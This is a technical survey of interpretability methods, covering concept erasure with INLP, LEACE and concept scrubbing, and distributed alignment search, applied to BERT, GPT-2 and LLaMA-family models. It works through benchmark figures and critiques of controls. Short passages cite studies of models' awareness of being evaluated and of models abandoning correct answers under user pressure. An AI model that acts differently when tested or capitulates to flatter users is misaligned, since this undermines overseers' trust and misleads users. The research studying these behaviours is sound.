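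Suppose that in the two-coordinate example, a later layer uses only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so the output is unrelated to the class. Mean projection and LEACE leave the second coordinate unchanged, so the test correctly finds no effect. Two rounds of INLP set every activation to zero, which changes the output even though the layer never used the class. Removing two random directions would have the same effect, so the control would show that the change is not evidence that the layer uses the class.

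Comparing against the removal of a random subspace doesn't control for features that merely correlate with the concept. To control for them, Elazar and colleagues attach the correct label to each edited activation, as a vector of 32 trainable numbers, and retrain the final layer. If the model's accuracy fully recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the erasure must have removed something else too. Attaching the labels to unedited activations also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means reaching that higher accuracy, not just the original one.

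### Six properties of words in BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT, which can identify 94% of words correctly when the words are visible in its input. They ran INLP until a new probe was within one percentage point of the majority guess. All the figures except the number of directions are percentages, and the last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words:

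| | Directions removed | Majority guess | Probe | Concept erased | Random removal | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
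| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The result for 12 parts of speech is the clearest. Erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, and restoring the labels recovered the lost accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses them. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much, and restoring the labels recovered only part of the loss.

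They also conclude that a probe's accuracy does not predict how much the model uses a property, because the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (0.085). Six properties are too few to establish this, and the calculation uses raw accuracy, which ignores how easy each property is to guess. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but always guessing the most common class is already 86.1% accurate. If we rank the probes by how far they exceed this kind of guess, the correlation with the loss in word prediction is 0.77, but with six properties that is not statistically significant either.

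Phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion. Probes predicted them about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing, but erasing them from the last layer did not make BERT any worse at predicting words. BERT may still have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

BERT learned to predict masked words, so the researchers repeated the test with each target word masked. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. After the erasure, BERT often predicted a noun or a verb in place of a function word, such as "rotate" for "and". The number of these errors rose from 200 to 3,982 among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. We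 would expect such errors from a model that has lost information about parts of speech, so they are more convincing evidence than the drop in accuracy alone.

### The estimator can change the conclusion

The experiment in *LEACE* that located BERT's use of part of speech at layer 11 repeated this test with 18 classes and visible words. Belrose and colleagues also ran it with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, yet a probe could still do better than guessing. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8. A researcher would therefore locate BERT's use of part of speech in the middle of the network with INLP and near the end with LEACE.

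The LEACE result is more credible, partly because the random control in this experiment removed only 18 dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP. INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore only show where BERT is most sensitive to losing 360 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues had compared INLP with removing the same number of random directions at each layer, and they also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words. For masked words, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, so the layer where it matters most also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting.

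Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original tests with a matching random control for each method. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal:

| | Grammatical relation | 45 parts of speech | 12 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
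| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

INLP did less harm than its random control for the first two properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and both did much more harm than random removal. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to 96–97% after these two methods, but only to 87.1% after INLP removed grammatical relations.

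INLP failed partly because of how the researchers matched the control. They removed 779 random directions for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 parts of speech, which left at most three of the 768 dimensions. INLP's own directions overlap more. In the version with masked words, removing 900 of them reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent dimensions) by only 440. A random control should therefore match the number of dimensions removed, which can be much smaller than the number of directions the method returns.

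Mean projection and LEACE both remove the directions in which the class means differ, so comparing them isolates the effect of the projection's angle. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 14.6 points with mean projection and by 7.3 with LEACE, although both erased the same subspace, apart from estimation error. The angle matters here because the researchers did not retrain BERT's final layer.

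### Erasing a concept from every layer

Erasing a concept from one layer may not remove it from later layers. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, and probes in the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A layer that still receives information about the word's identity can recompute its part of speech.

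In a more extreme example, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase the direction for an object's spatial extent from the output of the model's first block. After the next attention step, which combines information from different positions, a linear probe could predict spatial extent almost as well as without the erasure.

Belrose and colleagues address this problem by erasing the concept from every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They argue that INLP would do too much damage for this and turn a language model's output into gibberish. With LEACE, the procedure is:

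1. Compute the input to the first layer for a large sample of labelled text.
2. Fit LEACE to these activations and apply it to them.
3. Run the layer on the edited activations to obtain the input to the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer.

The saved projections can then scrub the concept from the model's activations on new text. They must be fitted in sequence because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. For example, suppose the class means at the second layer of the untouched model differ by $(1,1)$. An orthogonal projection fitted to that model would remove the direction $(1,1)$. If scrubbing the first layer changes the difference to $(0,1)$, this projection leaves $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, and a probe can still predict the concept. A projection fitted after the first edit would remove $(0,1)$ completely.

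### Scrubbing part of speech from language models

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA models and four Pythia models, which predict each token from the preceding text. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the projections and as many to evaluate them. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. They measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower values are better. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without any context:

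| | Untouched | Random subspaces | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

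Removing a random subspace had almost no effect, while scrubbing part of speech more than doubled the loss in every model. For LLaMA 7B, using the context normally lowers the loss by 2.21 bits per byte compared with using token frequencies alone. Scrubbing with LEACE eliminated 47% of this reduction, and 59% of the corresponding reduction for LLaMA 30B.

SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection, damaged every model more than LEACE did. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL does more harm to other useful information, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

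LEACE probably leads to an overestimate too. The two largest Pythia models and the smallest one had a higher loss than the frequency baseline after LEACE scrubbing, and all seven models did after SAL scrubbing. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than this baseline, which ignores context completely, because the model could still rely on how common each token is.

At least two things besides the missing part-of-speech information could have raised the loss. First, the later layers never encountered scrubbed activations during training, so they may make confident but wrong predictions. LEACE makes the smallest edit it can at each layer, but even a small edit can have a large effect on later layers, and the effects of dozens of edits can add up. Second, part of speech correlates with other properties, such as word frequency. Determiners are much more common than most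 nouns, so making the class means equal may also remove information about frequency. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models rely on something in the scrubbed subspaces, but the increase in loss doesn't measure how much they rely on part of speech.

### Better controls than a single random subspace

Using a random subspace of equal rank as the control can make the damage look more specific to the concept than it is. In BERT, 18 random dimensions out of 768 contain on average 2.3% of an activation's squared length. The directions in which class means differ may contain much more, so removing them may disturb the model more even if the concept is irrelevant to its output.

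For this reason, *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses random erasure that matches LEACE in energy (squared length). It erases negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT and checks whether the damage is specific to the erased concept. Eight of 11 such checks passed. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with sparse autoencoders, between 26 chosen latents and random ones that are active equally often and equally strongly.

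A single random subspace may also be unrepresentative. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users, compares each four-dimensional subspace with 20 random ones, using thresholds set beforehand. The concept's subspace must have an effect above 0.5, and the absolute effects of the random subspaces must have a median below 0.10 and a 95th percentile below 0.20. One model, Gemma-4, failed the random control, so the study does not count it among the interpretable results.

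Another option is to remove a different meaningful direction. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) removes a direction for topics that are politically sensitive in China and compares the result with removing directions for sentiment and formality. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that removing the direction under study in Minerva-7B corrected 11 of 25 answers. Removing the direction for the true answer changed 12 outputs but corrected none, so a disturbance of similar size was not enough to produce the corrections.

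### Narrower concepts in newer models

Belrose and colleagues asked for tests of concepts much narrower than part of speech, with measures of behaviour as well as loss. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.3 70B. On 42 of 100 prompts involving a conflict of values, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The researchers split the prompts in half and used one half to compute the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of response, at layer 40 just before the response began. They then removed this direction at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half, and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

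| Clarifying questions | First test, out of 50 | Second test, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 21 | 23 |
| Direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The random control changed the wording of most responses but hardly changed how often the model asked a question. The two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82. This is fairly strong evidence that the model uses the direction. However, the random control is mild, since it removes one direction out of 8,192, which on average contains about 0.01% of an activation's squared length.

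It is less clear what the direction represents, because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and the direction may partly represent this ambiguity. A probe on a much smaller Llama model could predict the responses with 72% balanced accuracy, even though that model had not produced any of them. The maximum for the 70-billion-parameter model was 87%. If the direction does represent ambiguity, removing it would make the model ask fewer questions because it represents the prompts as less ambiguous, without affecting any separate representation of the choice to ask. Unlike concept scrubbing, using the same direction at every layer also does not guarantee linear guardedness at each one.

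In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether removing a direction makes a model less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They used 568 trivia questions and several kinds of objection, such as expressing doubt or claiming that an expert disagrees. To keep the direction from representing question difficulty, they computed the mean difference between giving in and holding firm within each question, then averaged the results. Before collecting data, they decided that a usable direction must have an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions.

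In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction reached 0.778, removing it at every layer lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), about a quarter of the original rate. Removal had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction barely passed the threshold at 0.710, or in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction had failed the threshold and served as a negative control.

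Aamir and Bin Adil infer that the quality of the probe predicts whether the direction affects behaviour. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The estimated reduction in the 1.5B model was 2.1 points, and its interval overlaps heavily with the 7B model's. Removing a failed direction from a smaller model is also a different control from removing a random direction from the 7B model, which would show how much the rate there changes when any subspace of the same rank is removed.

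Researchers studying models' awareness of being tested have more often added or subtracted a direction than erased one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that doing this at several layers of an 8-billion-parameter model changed the model's results on three tasks, while random directions had no effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that interpreting such results requires assuming that the edit changes the model's awareness, which then changes its behaviour. If the direction overlaps with the one for refusal, the edit could make the model refuse more or less often without involving awareness.

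The study therefore restricts its edit to directions at right angles to the refusal direction. An erasure test could take the same precaution, but if the concept's mean difference has a component along the refusal direction, that component would remain, and a linear probe could still use it to predict the concept.

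## Searching for the subspace that changes the output

The deletion tests in the previous section start from a subspace that another method has found. Researchers can also search directly for a subspace that controls the model's output. They swap the activations' components in a candidate subspace between two inputs, and train the subspace until the swap changes the output as expected.

### Interchange interventions

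In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers run the model on a base input and a source input, replace part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and let the remaining layers process the result. This swap tests whether giving a concept a different value produces the output that matches that value, whereas deleting the concept tests whether the model needs it. Huang and Hahn used such swaps to score the subspaces found by neighbour distance minimization.

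To predict that output, we need a causal model, which is a simple algorithm the network might be using. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives an example from addition. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The base input is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source input is 30 + 47, where it is 0. With the source's carry, the answer to the base problem should change from 42 to 32. If swapping part of the activation produces 32, that is evidence that this part represents the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

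### Distributed alignment search

The part to swap need not be a set of individual coordinates, because a network can spread one variable over many of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore rotate the activations before swapping. If the columns of $Q$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, and $x_b$ and $x_s$ are the base and source activations, the new activation is

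$$x' = x_b + QQ^\top(x_s - x_b)$$

It matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the subspace as follows:

1. Write down a causal model and choose one of its variables.
2. Collect pairs of inputs, and use the causal model to compute the output that swapping the variable should produce.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions $k$, and start from a random rotation.
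4. Swap $k$ of the rotated coordinates, undo the rotation and run the remaining layers.
5. Change the rotation slightly to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's output and the predicted output, leaving the network's weights fixed. Then return to step 4.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the swap with a network small enough to work through by hand. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

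$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive:

| Input | $(h_1, h_2)$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.80 |

Suppose the variable is the first input, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). After the swap both inputs should count as 1, so the causal model predicts "true". Swapping $h_1$ gives (0.60, 0.94) and a result of −0.26, which is "false". Suppose we instead swap the component along the direction $u = (0.94, 0.34)$. This component is 0 for the base activation and 1 for the source activation, so the swap adds $u$ to the base activation. This gives (0.60, 1.28) and a result of 0.08, which is "true".

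The component along $u$ always equals the first input, so swapping it gives the predicted output for all 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping $h_1$ instead fails for only one of the 16, so a researcher who tested a few pairs could easily accept the wrong direction.

DAS doesn't learn the number of dimensions, so researchers have to try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask that training adjusts along with the rotation.

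### What a successful swap identifies

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to small networks that take two pairs of objects and should output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for whether each pair matches. Swapping the activations in these subspaces between inputs gave the predicted output every time, while swapping individual neurons gave it at most 73% of the time. Both scores were measured on the examples used for training.

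They then checked whether the subspace for the first pair merely stored the two objects, leaving later layers to compute whether they match. They searched within this subspace for the first object's identity and reached only 51% accuracy, about chance. The subspace therefore seems to represent the relation itself.

The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the variable was whether the first word implies the second. DAS again reached 100%, but the second search found the identity of the first word inside the subspace with up to 98% accuracy. Since the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them, a perfect score can mean that the subspace contains the information later layers need to compute the variable.

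DAS can also score above chance on a network that does not compute the variable. On untrained networks, its accuracy stayed at chance when the networks were small, but rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues take these results as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. That conclusion seems too strong, because the large random networks did not compute the variable either, and language models also have large layers.

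### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap can also produce the right change but alter other answers that should stay the same. If we replace the entire activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo", the model's answer about the continent changes as it should, but so do its answers about the country and the language. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on attributes of named entities, introduced tests for both effect and isolation. Swapping one attribute's subspace should change the answer about that attribute and leave the others as they were. Isolation is the counterpart of low interference in the probe tests.

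The benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of DAS with a multi-task objective did best. The objective also improved a method that selects existing coordinates, so part of the gain came from the objective rather than the rotation.

### Learned subspaces, principal components and autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with three alternatives that learn only which original coordinates, which principal components or which latents of published sparse autoencoders to swap. All four methods used the causal model's predictions to learn what to swap. One task used four-choice school science questions, and its causal model had two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. To distinguish these variables, some source questions differed from the base question in both the position of the right answer and the letters used for the choices. Swapping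 in the source's position should make the model output the letter at that position in the base question, while swapping in the source's letter should make it output that letter.

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| | DAS | Original coordinates | Principal components | Autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
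| Gemma 2 2B, answer position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) |
| Gemma 2 2B, answer letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) |
| Gemma 2 2B, carry in addition | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) |

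Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best and that autoencoder latents are no better than the original coordinates. On the science questions, the latents were worse by 9 to 14 points on average. But at the best layer, selected coordinates or principal components beat DAS in three of the six rows, so its advantage is partly that it works across more layers. No method did well on the carry, perhaps because the models don't add numbers the way the causal model does.

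Later work has improved on some of these scores. The region-based method of Shafran and colleagues outperformed autoencoders on every task they tried, and it nearly matched selected coordinates in Gemma on simpler multiple-choice questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports substantial gains from methods that transform the activations nonlinearly and therefore no longer find a linear subspace.

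### A swap can activate a dormant direction

A swap can produce the predicted output even if the model normally produces that output in some other way. A swap along one direction works only if the two inputs differ along it and the output depends on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can get these two properties by combining two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, along which the inputs differ but which doesn't affect the rest of the network. The other is a dormant direction, which would affect the output if its value changed but has the same value for both inputs.

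Their smallest example has three hidden neurons. The network receives a number $x$, computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third passes on $x$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, the activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(3,0,3)$. Swapping only the first neuron or only the second leaves the output at 1, while swapping only the third changes it to 3.

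Now swap along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two neurons. The components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $3/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1,0)$ to the base activation:

$$(1,0,1) + (1,1,0) = (2,1,1), \qquad 2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$$

The output is exactly the same as the source's, even though the third neuron still has its base value. The difference in the disconnected neuron has activated the dormant neuron, which is 0 for every ordinary input.

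### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model should continue with the name that occurs only once. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. The MLP (feed-forward part) of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

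Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a name-order direction after the last word, both in the 3,072 hidden activations of this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. The residual stream is the running sum to which every part of the network adds its output. They swapped the component along each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much this lowered the model's log odds for the right name over the repeated one. A drop of 100% would make the two names equally likely.

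| Swapped part | Drop in log odds | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the MLP activation along one direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP maps this 3,072-dimensional activation to only 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. Removing the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions eliminated most of the effect, as expected if the direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one.

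Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences used different names, objects and wording from the training sentences. The result also doesn't seem to depend much on what the MLP had learned. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They argue that any MLP between two components that pass information through the residual stream is likely to contain such a direction. In GPT-2 XL, similar directions changed the model's answers to factual prompts.

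The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Here the disconnected part consists of the directions that three of the name-copying heads ignore, and removing it made little difference. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the one to which these heads' attention is most sensitive. DAS can therefore find directions that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues recommend applying it to the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the swap, and checking the result with more than its effect on the output:

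- Swap the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects.
- Remove the part of the direction that later components ignore, and repeat the swap.
- Compare how widely ordinary inputs vary along the removed part and along the part that remains. If they hardly vary along the remaining part, it may be dormant.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also covers explanations that anyone would want to keep. The three-neuron network shows how this can happen. We can write the direction of the third neuron as a sum of two perpendicular vectors:

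$$(0,0,1) = \left(\tfrac{1}{3},\,-\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

Moving along the first vector doesn't change the output, since $2 \times (-\tfrac{1}{3}) + \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. Every ordinary activation $(x,0,x)$ has zero component along the second vector. The obviously right direction is therefore also the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

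Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates of this network exchanges the two roles. They answer that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which have different functions. They also consider another reading of the GPT-2 result, in which the MLP has two subspaces that both represent name order but cancel each other out. They find this unlikely because it would require nearly exact cancellation in many layers.

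Wu and colleagues also attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Where such an effect is well supported, they would treat it as evidence of latent causal structure in the network. This is reasonable if we want to know what an edit could make the model do. But the experiment with random weights is strong evidence that GPT-2 does not normally use the MLP direction to choose the name, because a layer that has learned nothing can also have such a direction.

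### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, even the direction that passed the tests had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such an excess comes largely from the training objective. They compare against a swap of the whole activation, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself passes on from that location.

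Let $\Delta = x_s - x_b$ be the difference between the two activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output per unit of movement in each direction. For small differences, swapping the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, and swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If we add up these effects over a complete set of perpendicular directions, we get $w \cdot \Delta$ again. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together move the output back. For a single pair, the largest possible effect is

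$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose that a later layer computes the best classifier's score, $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$, and that we swap activations from one class to the other. Swapping the whole activation changes the score by 2 on average, as does swapping only along the mean difference or only along the classifier's weights. Swapping along the direction halfway between those two changes it by 2.28, and swapping at right angles to the halfway direction changes it by −0.28. The halfway direction has the largest effect, but this is no reason to prefer it to the other two as the concept's direction.

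If $w$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, swapping the whole activation doesn't change the output, but swapping only its component along the direction halfway between them does. That halfway direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

DAS with cross-entropy tends towards the halfway direction because the loss keeps falling as the predicted output becomes more certain. An objective that targets a fixed effect doesn't reward exceeding that effect.

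### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, training a single direction each time. They started with the final activation at the last position, just before the model computes its output. Swapping the whole activation there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Where a larger effect was possible, the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of replacing the input.

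They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the input. The resulting effect was typically within 3% of that target. Only the objective had changed, so this is good evidence that the objective produced most of the excess.

On tasks with two possible answers, the angle between $w$ and the average difference also predicted the largest possible effect to within about 6% in most models. The median angle was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the theory gives a largest possible effect 3.3 times that of the whole activation.

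They compared the two kinds of swap at 18,221 places earlier in the network, across the six smallest models. Swapping the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of them. In one film review, for example, swapping the whole activation of a verb at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping the DAS direction had 86%.

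At 4,300 places, swapping the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, but swapping only the part along the DAS direction did. The median effect was only 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Holding the model's attention at its original values removed 75% of the total effect, so the learned directions seem to work largely by changing which words the model attends to. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare these effects to what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls pernicious divergence, in which an intervention activates a hidden pathway.

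The squared error did not solve the problem here when its target was the effect of replacing the whole input, because one place in the network normally produces only part of that effect. It came close when its target was the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. The mean difference between the classes also came close, although it was not trained to change the output.

### What to report beside a learned effect

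These results matter most for comparisons that rank methods by the size of their effect. In CausalGym, an earlier benchmark with 29 grammatical tasks, DAS's median score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of swapping the whole activation, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models, almost all of DAS's lead came from effects beyond what swapping the whole activation could produce at the same places.

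*RAVEL* and *MIB* mostly count correct outputs. This can hide an excess effect when every output is already correct, but it doesn't remove the excess. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places where DAS had a larger effect, it also had significantly higher accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not rescore the published *MIB* results, so it is unclear how much of DAS's lead there has the same cause. The whole activation is also a poor reference for isolation, because replacing it changes every attribute at once and so must fail the tests that require the others to stay the same.

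They recommend three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the input, and keep the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this one, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole activation has no effect but the learned direction does, don't treat this as evidence that the network uses that place.

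The argument about adding effects is approximate and applies only to perpendicular directions and subspaces. Nonlinear methods need the comparison at least as much. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a match between a network and a causal model is meaningless if there are no limits on the transformation. Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments tested swaps in models without instruction training, so the numbers don't apply to erasure or steering.

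The comparison also measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole activation, although the other tests suggest the model uses it.
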